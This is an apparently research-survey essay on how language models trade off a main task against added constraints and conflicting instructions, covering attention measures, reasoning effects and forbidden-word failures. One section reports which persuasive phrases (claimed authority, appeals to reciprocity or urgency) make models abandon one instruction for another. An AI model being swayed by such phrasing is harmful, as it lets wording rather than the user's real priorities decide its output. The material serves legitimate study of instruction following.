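Longer wording alone lowers scores by 2 to 7 points. Qi and colleagues call this loss negligible, and it is small in absolute terms, but the total drop with constraints is only 9 to 14 points. On average, the longer wording accounts for about half of that drop. The gap between the first two columns, 3 to 8 points, is a better estimate of the effect of the constraints themselves in maths. The published control covers only maths, where the losses were smallest, so we can't say how much of GLM-Z1-32B's collapse in code comes from longer wording.

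The task-first instruction is the most direct test of misprioritisation, because it tells the model which part of the prompt matters more. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 2.8 points, about half of the gap to the reworded version, and changed the other five models' scores by at most 1.2 points in either direction. If the models failed only because they couldn't tell which part mattered more, the instruction should have helped more. Changing the order had no consistent effect either, and telling GLM-Z1-32B to think first lowered its score by another 12 points.

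In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer, on 420 maths problems with and without one to three added constraints. They compared accuracy across all the problems, so problems solved only with the constraints could offset those solved only without them. Twenty-one of the models solved fewer problems with the constraints. Qwen3-32B fell only from 72.6 to 70.0 per cent, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 59.8 to 36.4. The constraints were not self-evident, and some, such as answering in Chinese or repeating the question word for word, could have made the problems harder. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the loss is just a product of how SustainScore is calculated.

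One of the two exceptions, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, shows that a model can keep solving problems by ignoring the constraints. It solved slightly more problems with constraints than without, but met all the constraints in only 15.5 per cent of cases. In tests by Qi and colleagues, it kept 95.8 per cent of its maths answers, but its IFEval score was 52.8 per cent, compared with 87.4 per cent for an ordinary assistant built on the same base. Qi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, may make it more robust to constraints, but ignoring the constraints would also explain this model's result. The evidence for their suggestion is stronger for AceReason-Nemotron-14B, which kept 92.1 per cent of its answers and followed instructions almost as well as its ordinary counterpart. However, that counterpart kept 90.3 per cent, which left little room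 for improvement.

### Obeying the constraint and losing the task

In most of the tests above, we don't know whether the model met the constraints when it failed the task. Qi and colleagues measured both constraint compliance and accuracy by requiring eight models to include between 1 and 16 particular keywords in their solutions to maths problems. The models met more than 94 per cent of these requirements on average, but solved only 84 per cent of the problems. Most of the drop in accuracy came with the first five keywords, and adding more had little further effect.

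Even one constraint causes much of the drop in scores. When the researchers tested 15 small and medium-sized models with one constraint at a time, the average score across the three kinds of task was 77.2 per cent for length, 77.4 for keywords, 82.3 for style, 84.1 for method and 85.0 for structure. With all five constraints, the same models averaged about 73 per cent. This fits the idea that some answers were so fragile that any addition to the prompt could disrupt them, though the lower scores for length and keywords suggest that the content of the constraint matters too.

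Keywords were especially harmful in code, where the average fell to 70.0 per cent. One task was to write a C function called `are_intervals_intersecting`, which checks whether two ranges of numbers overlap. The added constraint required function or variable names that included "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the correct logic but named the function `are_close_intervals_intersecting`. A program that calls the function by its original name would not find it, so the code would not work as requested. This is a clear case of misprioritisation, but the constraint is less harmless than "self-evident" suggests, because the prompt already specified the names of the function and its four inputs. The model could follow every instruction only by adding a variable that the task didn't need.

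Other failures matter less to a user. Qi and colleagues read 50 failed answers and divided them into reasoning errors, such as the wrong crab total, and output specification errors, where the main solution is right but its form or completeness is not. Output specification errors range from a missing unit to a program that ignores an important case. The crab prompt, for example, also asked for four hash signs before the final number, so a solution that gave 122 without them could fail an automatic check even though the number was correct. Models trained to write out their reasoning were more prone to output specification errors. SustainScore counts both kinds as failures, so it overstates how often models miss the user's primary goal.

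### Shorter answers and answers in JSON

A constraint can also make an answer less thorough without making it wrong. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven assistants on 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons, with and without bans on commas, bullet points, the word "the" and similar features. The models obeyed most of the bans more than 90 per cent of the time. But when GPT-4o compared each answer with the model's usual one, it rated the new answer 17 to 48 per cent less comprehensive, depending on the model. Ten human raters found losses of similar size in the three models they assessed. In a check of individual facts, the answers written under a ban kept only about half of those in the usual answers.

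The models' usual answers contain commas, so a ban on commas might make a full answer hard to write. To test this, the researchers let three of the models answer freely and then rewrite their answers without commas. The rewritten answers kept 59 to 96 per cent of the original length, compared with 13 to 52 per cent when the models had to obey the ban from the start. Length isn't the same as quality, but this suggests that the models could often have said more while obeying the ban.

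The same study tested a constraint similar to the tenant's request for a friendly tone. An instruction to sound professional reduced comprehensiveness by 12.6 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 20.2 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, although it didn't limit content. An ordinary scoring method could easily miss such a loss, just as someone who hasn't read the lease may not notice what a summary leaves out. When a judge rated Llama's answers one at a time, the average drop across the bans was 3.5 per cent, but when it saw both versions side by side, the drop was 23.4 per cent.

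The models showed no consistent loss before they were trained to act as assistants. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues therefore argue that this training makes full answers depend on a few familiar forms, and that a model gives a short reply when it can't use them.

The evidence on data formats is less consistent. Developers often ask for answers in JSON, a format that other programs can read. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, report that merely asking for JSON or a similar format caused most of the accuracy loss in six open models, while most recent closed models lost little or nothing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports almost the reverse. On three open models, asking for JSON did little harm or even helped. The larger losses came from software that blocked every token that would break the format, ranging from 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B to 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

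The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the disagreement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* used school-level maths. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) used a much harder set and found that answering in JSON lowered GPT-4o's score by 12.2 points and the weaker GPT-4o mini's by 28.0. When GPT-4o could reason first and format its answer afterwards, it did better than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell to 10 per cent when it had to submit its answer through a form meant for software, because it filled in the fields without writing any working.

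This resembles the car wash prompts that required a choice on the first line. That format made answers worse by leaving no room to work them out first, and it could do so even for a model that weighted every part of the prompt correctly.

### How the constraint attention score works

Qi and colleagues suspected that models which fail under self-evident constraints attend too much to those constraints. To test this, they recorded seven models' attention weights as the models solved maths problems, then calculated a *constraint attention score* for each answer token.

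For one attention head at one step, they rank the tokens written so far, including the prompt, by attention weight. They take the smallest group whose weights add up to at least half of the total. They then compare how common constraint tokens are in that group with how common they are in the whole text:

$$c = \frac{|T \cap C| \,/\, |T|}{|C| \,/\, N}.$$

$T$ is the group of most-attended tokens, $C$ is the set of constraint tokens, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the text so far. The researchers average $c$ over all heads in the last four layers. A value of 1 means constraint tokens are no more common among the most-attended tokens than elsewhere.

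Take a text of 20 tokens, of which 4 belong to the constraint. Suppose the four largest weights are 0.20, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10. The first three add up to 0.49, which is just short of half, so $T$ contains all four. If two of them are constraint tokens, then

$$c = \frac{2/4}{4/20} = \frac{0.5}{0.2} = 2.5 .$$

Qi and colleagues found that the score was higher in failed answers than in successful ones at most steps. It rose in both groups as the answers went on, but more steeply in the failed ones, so the gap was widest near the end.

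However, the score counts tokens and ignores how much weight each one has, so it does not measure attention share. In the example, the two constraint tokens could have weights of 0.20 and 0.16, or 0.13 and 0.10. The score would be 2.5 in both cases, even though the combined weight would be 0.36 in the first and 0.23 in the second.

It also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the model writes another 20 tokens, which together take 15 per cent of the head's attention. All the older weights shrink by 15 per cent. The four largest still add up to just over 0.50, so $T$ stays the same, but the constraint is now only 4 tokens out of 40. The score becomes

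$$c = \frac{2/4}{4/40} = 5 .$$

The score has doubled, although every constraint token receives less attention than before. Some of the rise in both curves may therefore come from the text getting longer. This could also widen the gap between the curves if failed answers are longer than successful ones, which is plausible if harder problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. Comparing answers of the same length on problems of the same difficulty would show how much of the gap remains.

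### Whether attention causes the failure

Even if a gap remained after such a comparison, it would only be a correlation. Attention to the constraints might distract the model from the problem. But a model that has already made a mistake might also attend more to the constraints late in its answer because it has little left to work out, in which case the high attention would be a result of the failure.

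Timing helps separate these explanations in individual cases. In the crab problem, every number was right until the model added them up near the end, so attention to the 18-sentence minimum could have contributed to the error. If a model chooses the wrong equation in its second sentence, high attention in its last sentence cannot have caused the mistake. The published curves average over many answers, so they don't show whether the score rises before or after the first mistake. Marking the first wrong step in each failed solution would be a fairly easy way to find out.

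The output specification errors also complicate the result, because an answer with the right number in the wrong format counts as a failure. Models usually write the final answer at the end, where the gap is largest. Attention to the constraints at that point might make a model get the format required by the task itself wrong, without affecting its reasoning. Splitting the attention curves by type of error would test this.

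At least one effect of a constraint begins before the model writes anything. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used a simple linear formula to predict the length of an answer from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The formula explained 51 to 94 per cent of the variation in length in five assistants. This doesn't show that the internal state causes the short answer, and it concerns length rather than correct sums. But it makes it less likely that the problem starts with attention late in the answer.

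The most direct test would be to lower the model's attention to the constraints and see whether it again solves the problems it began to fail when they were added. Qi and colleagues didn't try this, and they describe excessive attention only as a plausible explanation. Showing that engineers can cause over-focus by raising attention doesn't replace this test.

### Reasoning that loses the constraint

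The opposite problem appears when researchers score the constraints and not the task. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared models' direct answers with answers they gave after thinking step by step about the constraints in the prompt. They used IFEval, which has 541 prompts with rules such as a minimum word count, and ComplexBench, where some constraints depend on others. Reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and all 14 on ComplexBench.

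The size of the loss varied widely. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6 to 90.2 and DeepSeek-V3 from 85.2 to 84.3. On ComplexBench, DeepSeek-V3 lost only 0.1 points. But a strong model could also lose a good deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval when it answered directly, yet fell from 86.5 to 79.5.

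After reading the answers, the researchers found that reasoning helped with some rules and hurt with others. One prompt required a cover letter to end with an exact phrase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop after the phrase when it answered directly, but with reasoning it identified that nothing could follow the phrase and left the full stop out. In other cases, the model planned the content carefully and then broke a simple rule about length or capital letters, or added a helpful explanation that the rules didn't allow.

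Two of the published examples are less convincing. In one, the user wanted a hotel advertisement without commas but asked the model to first repeat the request, in a sentence that contained a comma. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed without reasoning because it left that sentence out, and failed with reasoning because it copied the sentence, comma included. This is closer to a conflict between two rules than to a lapse of attention. In the other, the model wrote an Italian haiku without commas but failed because its reasoning contained them. Li, Yu and colleagues state that they scored only the final answer, so this example suggests that the scoring sometimes penalized reasoning unfairly.

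To look for a cause, they measured the average attention weight on each constraint token:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} a_j ,$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$, averaged over the heads in a layer. They then averaged $\alpha$ over the final answer, leaving out the reasoning, and subtracted the value with reasoning from the value without it. In most cases the difference was positive, which means that the answer drew less on the constraints after the model had reasoned. The drop was larger, especially in the early and middle layers, where reasoning had made the answer worse. When reasoning helped, attention to the constraints often rose as the answer began. The published comparisons cover two very small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

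Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the reasoning adds hundreds of tokens that take attention from the prompt. But the added length alone doesn't explain why the drop was larger in the failures. In these two models, the length of the reasoning had almost no correlation with whether the reasoning helped.

### Testing the same model with reasoning on and off

*When Thinking Fails* used differently worded prompts for the conditions with and without reasoning. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoided this difference by using models with a built-in setting that turns reasoning on or off. On IFEval, the five Qwen3 models lost between 0.55 and 3.52 points with reasoning on. Three of the four Hunyuan models gained, by up to 3.33 points, and the fourth stayed level. Reasoning therefore doesn't always lower overall compliance.

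Although the average changes were small, between 10 and 20 per cent of the prompts switched between pass and fail in the Qwen3 models. Reasoning helped with rules that require planning across the whole answer, such as a word count, and hurt with rules about exact form, such as using only lower-case letters or no commas. Senthil Kumar grouped the rules after seeing the Qwen3 results, so a clear split was likely in those models, but the Hunyuan models then showed the same split.

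The average loss for rules about exact form was 8.5 points, but it shrank to about 2 points when Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths. A longer answer gives a model more chances to write a stray comma, so much of the loss may come from length rather than from forgetting the rule.

Models also broke rules they had discussed in their reasoning. For the planning rules, the reasoning was most closely related to the rule in cases where adding the rule had changed a pass into a fail, though there were only 39 such cases. Making a model think about a constraint may not be enough to make it comply.

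Senthil Kumar also intervened inside four of the Qwen3 models. When a model passed a rule in one mode and failed it in the other, he copied values from the passing run into the failing one, one layer at a time. He copied only values computed while the model read the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning. For 52 per cent of the failures on exact form and 31 per cent of those on planning, at least one such change repaired the failure. Replacing the output of an attention layer worked about as often as replacing the output of a layer that processes each token separately. This result therefore gives no reason to single out attention as the source of the failure, although attention still carries information between tokens in both cases.

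### What restores compliance

Li, Yu and colleagues tried four remedies for the losses from reasoning. They showed the model worked examples, asked it to check and revise its answer, let it decide whether to reason, and trained a separate classifier to decide for it.

The worked examples had very uneven effects. They raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on IFEval from 79.5 to 87.4 per cent, but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 77.3 to 44.5. Checking and revising helped 11 of the 14 models on IFEval and hurt 10 of them on ComplexBench. Letting the model choose whether to reason helped every model on ComplexBench, although models often chose to reason when it didn't help.

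The classifier gave the most consistent gains over always reasoning. It raised Llama-3-8B's IFEval score from 59.0 to 69.7 per cent, but the model scored 75.2 per cent when it never reasoned. Of the 13 models with published figures, 10 did better on IFEval without reasoning than with the classifier, and the two approaches scored about the same on ComplexBench. A developer who cares only about these constraints could skip training a classifier. The classifier makes more sense for an assistant that must also solve problems that require reasoning.

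Checking and revising did better by this standard. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's IFEval score from 90.6 per cent for direct answers to 92.1 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 63.6 to 74.3 per cent. Like writing freely and then removing the commas, it lets the model deal with the constraints after it has produced an answer.

### Too much attention and too little

Qi and colleagues associate failure with more attention to constraints, while Li, Yu and colleagues associate it with less. These results are compatible because the two groups define failure differently. In the maths tests by Qi and colleagues, an answer fails if it doesn't solve the problem, whether or not it obeys the constraints. For Li, Yu and colleagues, an answer fails if it breaks a constraint. For example, a model asked to summarise a lease "in a friendly tone" might leave out the rent if it attended too much to the tone, or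 include the rent but use legal language if it attended too little.

The measures also differ. Both follow attention from the answer back to the constraint tokens and average over many heads. For their constraint attention score, Qi and colleagues count how many constraint tokens are among the most-attended ones, correct for the length of the text and use only the last four layers. Li, Yu and colleagues average the attention weights themselves, make no correction for length, and find the largest differences in early and middle layers, which the constraint attention score leaves out. In the 20-token example above, adding 20 more tokens doubled the constraint attention score but would lower the average weight on the constraint by 15 per cent, so the two measures can move in opposite directions for the same head and the same text.

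There may be a right amount of attention to a constraint, where too much would hurt the solution and too little would lead the model to break the constraint. Neither group varied attention directly or compared it with both outcomes in the same answers. The nearest evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who limited how long models could reason about maths problems. The models then obeyed more of the constraints and solved fewer of the problems. This shows a trade-off between the two goals, but shorter reasoning changes much more than attention. A better test would use the same problems, because their solutions and constraints can be scored separately, and change only the attention on the constraint tokens. If there is a right amount, some middle setting should preserve both the solution and the constraints.

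## Which instruction wins when several compete

A middle level of attention could preserve both the solution and the constraints only if the prompt allows both. Some prompts don't, and others ask for more than a model can manage at once. In both cases, a user would want the model to keep whatever matters most. In experiments on such prompts, however, which instruction the model follows depends largely on its wording, how easy it is to follow and what kind of instruction it is.

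### Phrases that favour one instruction

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) tests whether wording alone can change which of two competing instructions a model follows. The researchers wrote 50 pairs of contradictory instructions. In one pair, the first instruction tells the model to argue that remote work clearly improves a team's productivity, and the second tells it to argue that remote work clearly reduces it. Both tell the model not to mention opposing views. The researchers put each pair in a single user message, tried both orders, and added a short phrase before the later instruction. They used 400 phrases of 3 to 19 words, none of which changed the task.

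The phrases fall into four classes. Hierarchical phrases claim authority or give an order, such as "Make this the sole focus right now". Social contract phrases appeal to a relationship or a favour owed, such as a mention of how patient the user has been. Emotional phrases express urgency or appeal to guilt or virtue. Narrative phrases present the instruction as part of a story, a hypothetical case or a legitimate project.

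Five open models answered the prompts, and a sixth model classified the answers. The researchers checked 200 of its classifications and agreed with all of them. They also ran the prompts with no phrase and with nonsense text in the same position. The table shows the average percentage of each type of answer.

| Text before the later instruction | Followed only the later one | Tried to follow both | Followed only the earlier one |
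|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 87.2 | 9.0 |
| Nonsense | 26.3 | 42.3 | 30.3 |
| Narrative | 37.8 | 40.4 | 21.2 |
| Emotional | 44.6 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Social contract | 45.4 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| Hierarchical | 55.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 |

Geng, Abend and colleagues report that meaningful phrases increased compliance with the later instruction by 43 to 233 per cent compared with nonsense text, depending on the model. In percentage points, the gains ranged from 12 to 28. The largest relative increase was for Kimi-K2, which started at only 12 per cent compliance. Compared with no phrase, the average gain was 43 points, but nonsense text alone produced about half of it. Some of the effect may therefore come from anything that sets the later instruction apart.

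Appeals to reciprocity had the highest average compliance, at 63 per cent, followed by claims to be someone in charge (62 per cent) and direct orders (57 per cent). Hypothetical framing and claims that other assistants had managed the task did no better than nonsense. The 13 strategies ranked in much the same order across the five models, so the pattern isn't specific to one company's training. But an appeal to reciprocity, such as a user mentioning that they have been patient, doesn't tell the model which instruction matters more.

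The position of the phrase also matters. When the researchers put phrases before the earlier instruction instead in a preliminary test, the models tried to follow both instructions in more than 60 per cent of cases, and the choice of phrase made much less difference. The researchers therefore used only the later position, where phrases were easier to compare. Their results are less informative about requests that open with the main goal, as many do.

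Appeals to popularity also had different effects in different experiments. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributed one of two conflicting constraints to a majority, such as 90 per cent of surveyed experts, and the other to a minority. Among answers that met exactly one constraint, the three models followed the majority in 62 to 78 per cent. Popularity was among the weakest appeals in the test with 400 phrases, but most of the phrases there were about other assistants being able to do the task, which is a poor reason to prefer it. Attributing the constraints to a chief executive and an intern had less consistent effects. GPT-4o mini followed the chief executive in 70 per cent of these answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in only 32 per cent. The researchers swapped the labels between the constraints, so labels with no effect would have given about 50 per cent.

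The effect of wording may also depend on the language. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) reports that instructions that worked together in English competed in Spanish, even though their meaning was the same. Mason attributes this to commands carrying different social force in different languages.

### When one of two constraints has to go

When a prompt presents all its instructions in the same neutral way, wording can't explain which one a model follows. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 types of constraint that a program can check. The models met about 71 per cent of constraints when each appeared alone. When given eight at once, they met about 41 per cent, and they met all eight in 5.7 per cent of cases.

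Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that no answer could satisfy. One bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". The table shows five of these conflicts, with the percentage of answers that met each constraint. It also shows how often models met the same type of constraint when it was the only one in a prompt.

| Constraint met more often | Alone | In the conflict | Constraint met less often | Alone | In the conflict |
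|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 98 | 73–100 | Avoid a letter | 47 | 0–7 |
| Use no digits | 99 | 84–91 | Include numbers with a given sum | 49 | 0 |
| Alternate sentence lengths | 87 | 56 | Change sentence length steadily | 52 | 7 |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86 | 62 | Never repeat a word | 47 | 2 |
| Solve an ordering puzzle | 65 | 33 | Avoid the letter "r" | 47 | 7 |

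Based on the last two rows, Vasileva suggests that models keep the constraint that took more planning. In the final row, every animal in the puzzle has an "r" in its name, so a model can't both list them in order and avoid the letter. Models solved the puzzle more often than they avoided the letter, even though compliance with ordering puzzles fell much faster than compliance with letter bans when Vasileva added more constraints to prompts that could be satisfied. Vasileva compares this pattern to the sunk-cost effect, in which people stick with something because they have already put work into it.

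The evidence for this is thin. Each of the two conflicts appeared in only three prompts, and Vasileva notes that the result needs replication. Since no answer could meet both constraints, the figures of 33 and 7 per cent mean that about 60 per cent of answers neither solved the puzzle nor avoided the letter.

A simpler explanation is also possible, because in all five rows the models more often met the constraint that was easier for them on its own. Letter bans hold up well as prompts get longer, but models meet them only 47 per cent of the time to begin with, and a single stray "r" breaks the rule. A model could therefore favour the puzzle without having put any effort into it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could pair a constraint that takes planning with a simple one, choosing two that models usually meet and meet equally often.

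Ease also makes sense of two results that otherwise seem to conflict. The models favoured including words over avoiding a letter, but avoiding digits over including numbers, so they had no general preference for including things over leaving them out. Including "telephone" takes one word, while a ban on "e" applies to every word of the answer.

### When many constraints have to go

In 389 of the impossible prompts, models faced a larger set of constraints that they couldn't all satisfy. They failed the hardest constraints most often. Models avoided a forbidden word in 90 to 100 per cent of answers and included required words in 53 to 73 per cent. But they wrote the exact number of words requested in only 2 to 7 per cent, and at most 6 per cent of answers contained a sentence that correctly stated its own length.

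The models were probably not choosing which constraints to drop. The ones described as "dropped first" may just be the ones they missed most often. Even when it was the only constraint, they wrote a sentence that correctly stated its own length only 22 per cent of the time. If they gave up some constraints to meet others, failing one should make success on another more likely. Vasileva checked 601 pairs of constraints and found a noticeable negative correlation in only one. Failures were mostly close to independent, and the clearest links were between constraints that relied on the same feature, such as the number of sentences.

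The number of other instructions doesn't seem to change the outcome of a direct conflict much. When Vasileva added two to six compatible constraints to the conflict between required words and a banned letter, models still included the words in 82 to 89 per cent of answers and avoided the letter in at most 4 per cent. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) instead measured how often a model chose one of the conflicting options at all. Going from two instructions to twelve, with a single conflict among them, lowered this rate by about 18 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 but had no clear effect on Qwen 3 or gpt-oss. Most of the drop came from one prompt layout.

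Studies disagree on whether the order of constraints affects how often models follow them. Vasileva shuffled the constraints and found almost no correlation between a constraint's position and whether models met it. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude, Gemini and Mixtral-8x7B followed constraints more often when they came later in the list. Its lists ran to at least 20 constraints, while Vasileva's had at most 12, which may explain part of the difference.

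### Why ease and planning don't track importance

The 200-word limit matters far more to the landlord, who is legally bound by it, than it would to the tenant, but counting words is equally hard for the model in both cases. If the model keeps the instructions that are easiest to follow, it would be equally likely to exceed the limit for either user. That risk would be smaller than Vasileva's results suggest, because a maximum is easier to meet than the exact counts in that test.

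Planning has the same problem, because an ordering puzzle takes as much work when it is the main request as when the user adds it for fun. A model that favored whichever instruction took more planning might often prioritize the primary goal, since goals tend to take more work than remarks about tone. But it would also favor a secondary detail that took a lot of planning. If the tenant asked for the summary as an acrostic, the model could put its effort into the first letters of the lines and leave out the notice period.

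Vasileva's prompts did not tell the models which constraint mattered most, so no model ignored a stated priority. The underlying tasks were also simple, such as writing a short essay about renewable energy, and Vasileva did not measure how well the models did them. The results show which details models keep when details conflict, but not how often a detail displaces the goal.

### Built-in preferences for kinds of constraint

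Geng, Li and colleagues measured what models do by default when two constraints conflict. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of constraints and put everything in the user's message, without saying which constraint should win. They tested each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so that order would not decide the outcome. The *constraint bias* is

$$CB = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{R_1 + R_2},$$

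where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of answers that meet only one constraint or only the other. If 60 per cent of answers are in lower case, 20 per cent are in capitals and the rest are mixed, the bias is $(0.6 - 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5$. A value of 0 means no preference, while 1 or −1 means that one constraint always wins among the answers that meet either.

The researchers tested six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Llama 3.1. Many of the biases were larger than 0.5 in size, meaning the model followed one constraint more than three times as often as the other. All six preferred lower case to capitals, at least ten sentences to fewer than five, and leaving out the words "awesome" and "need" to including them. They differed on word count. Qwen2.5-7B strongly preferred fewer than 50 words, while Llama-3.1-8B strongly preferred at least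 300.

Some of these preferences probably reflect the training text, where lower case is far more common than capitals. Models could also prefer lower case because that instruction is easier to follow, but ease doesn't readily explain why one model prefers shorter text while another of similar size prefers longer text. The researchers suggest that such differences come from how each developer designed and trained its model.

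This matters to a user whose goal conflicts with the model's default. Someone filling in a form that accepts only capitals needs capitals, even if they are unusual in ordinary text. The formula measures preferences only when nobody has assigned a priority. But even when told which constraint to follow, Llama-3.1-8B often returned to its usual preference.

A later study with a wider range of constraints also suggests that outcomes are fairly predictable. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested 41 pairs of conflicting constraints, with one constraint from a developer and the other from a user. They trained a simple classifier to predict which constraint Llama-3.1-8B would follow, based on the pair, who gave each constraint and the style in which each party phrased it. The classifier was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.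 They attribute this mainly to the constraints themselves, but some of the accuracy may come from the phrasing.

### Whether plain emphasis can mark the goal

Emphasising one instruction can affect which one a model follows, but a user can't rely on it. Direct orders such as "Make this the sole focus right now" led Qwen3-235B to follow only the emphasised instruction in 75 per cent of answers and Mistral-7B in 28 per cent. The ten best of the 400 phrases reached only 74 to 85 per cent, and all ten had the advantage of coming before the later instruction.

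Stating the priority outright is not much more reliable. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of *Control Illusion*, added a sentence to the user's message telling the model which constraint to follow if the two conflicted. The six models followed only that constraint in 19 to 47 per cent of answers. When the researchers also labelled the constraints, as in "Constraint 1: write in English", the range rose to 52 to 81 per cent. With labels, GPT-4o mini came close to the 85 per cent it scored when given a single constraint, but Llama-3.1-8B remained well below its equivalent score of 80 per cent. The favoured constraint was apparently in the developer's message, so the figures may differ when a user writes both constraints.

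Labels are therefore a better choice than a plain sentence, at least for these older models. They make it clear which words the priority applies to, which is harder to tell from "the most important thing is" in a long paragraph. But they are awkward in everyday use, and a user has to notice a possible conflict before labelling its two sides.

Most of this evidence concerns instructions that contradict each other, but the tenant wants a summary that is both complete and friendly. The experiment with 400 phrases counted an answer as a success for the phrase only if it followed one instruction and not the other. The tenant would be worse off if "make this the sole focus" produced a complete summary in stiff legal prose. In the closest test with compatible instructions, by Qi and colleagues, telling models to put the task first barely changed the SustainScore of five of the six models.

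Nobody seems to have tested the reverse case, in which a user emphasises a detail by accident. Suppose the tenant asks for the summary and then adds, "I've been very patient with you, so please keep it friendly." The tenant may only mean to be polite, but the remark puts one of the strongest kinds of phrase directly before the instruction about tone.

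## When a word in the prompt wins over what was asked about it

The tenant's remark about patience strengthens the instruction that follows it, but a word can also lead a model to violate the instruction that contains it. For example, a user who asks for the capital of France and adds "do not use the word Paris" sometimes gets the answer "Paris".

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, first released in January 2026, the independent researcher Shailesh Rana studied this failure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. The test used 2,500 prompts, each with one obvious answer, such as capitals and idioms with the last word missing ("a penny for your ___"). In each prompt, Rana told the model to answer with one word and forbade the obvious one. Rana collected 16 answers to each prompt, then found several errors in the code and reran every experiment. The figures below come from the corrected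 version unless otherwise noted.

### How strongly the model leans towards the word

Some forbidden words are much more tempting than others. To measure this, Rana removes the ban from the prompt and calculates how likely the model is to give the forbidden word $X$ as its answer. This probability is the *semantic pressure*:

$$P_0 = \sum_{s \in S(X)} p(s \mid c)\; p(\text{word ends} \mid c, s).$$

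The set $S(X)$ contains the ways of writing the word, with or without capitals and a leading space, and $c$ is the prompt without the ban. The second factor is the probability that the next token doesn't start with a letter or digit, so that "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". If the model writes "Paris" with probability 0.90 and "paris" with probability 0.02, and the word ends there 99 per cent of the time, then $P_0 = 0.92 \times 0.99 \approx 0.91$.

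The table shows how often the model used the word after the ban was back in the prompt.

| Probability of the word without the ban ($P_0$) | Prompts | Answers that used the word despite the ban (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9 |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9 |

The ban works more often than it fails, even in the last row, where the model would have said the word at least 80 per cent of the time without it. Across all the prompts, about 23 per cent of answers broke the ban. The test is also hard because the ban rules out the best answer and the model can only reply with one word, so it can't say "the city on the Seine" instead.

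Models follow bans better when they have more room. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 Italian cards from the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using a list of related ones. When the prompt named the forbidden words, 91.2 per cent of the descriptions by Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, followed the rules, compared with 34.0 per cent when it did not. GPT-OSS-20B managed 72.2 per cent without reasoning and 97.4 per cent with it. So naming a word does not generally make a model say it. The first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* advised users not to name the banned word and to write, for example, "do not mention any cities", but Rana had not tested that advice. The nearest comparison on the Taboo cards left the forbidden words out of the prompt and pushed Gemma's internal state away from them instead, and only 55.7 per cent of those descriptions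 followed the rules.

A model that uses a forbidden word isn't always putting a secondary detail ahead of the main goal. In Taboo, avoiding the forbidden words is part of the main goal, because a description that contains one loses the round. But if someone bans the word "Paris" and really wants to know the capital of France, "Paris" is more useful to them than "Lyon", which obeys the ban but is wrong. The experiments are relevant here mainly because they let researchers look inside a model while a single word competes with the instruction around it.

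### How far the ban lowers the probability

Rana also calculated $P_1$, the probability of the word with the ban in place, and defined suppression as

$$\Delta P = P_0 - P_1 .$$

In the first version of the paper, the ban lowered the word's average probability from about 0.30 to 0.08 when the model succeeded (22.8 percentage points) and from about 0.71 to 0.66 when it failed (5.2 points). These figures are provisional because one of the errors was that the prompts lacked the chat formatting Qwen expects.

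The difference is also less informative than it looks. A model picks words according to their probability, so answers mostly fail when the forbidden word stays likely. If we sort answers by outcome and find that the ban had less effect in the failures, we have largely redescribed the failure. We still need to explain why the ban lowers the word's probability in one prompt and barely changes it in another.

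### Attention to the word and to the negation

The first version explained the failures by attention. To forbid "Paris", the user has to write "Paris", and the model might respond to the name while neglecting the "do not" in front of it. At the step where the model chooses its answer, Rana subtracted the attention on the negation from the attention on the forbidden word in the instruction. A positive result was the main sign of what the paper called priming, and 87.5 per cent of the failures met the paper's criteria for it.

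The first version didn't report how often the same pattern occurred when the model obeyed, so readers had nothing to compare that figure with. The corrected version gives the rates mentioned earlier, 90 per cent in failures and 93 per cent in successes. If we took 100 answers of each kind and guessed "failure" whenever we saw the pattern, we would be wrong slightly more often than right.

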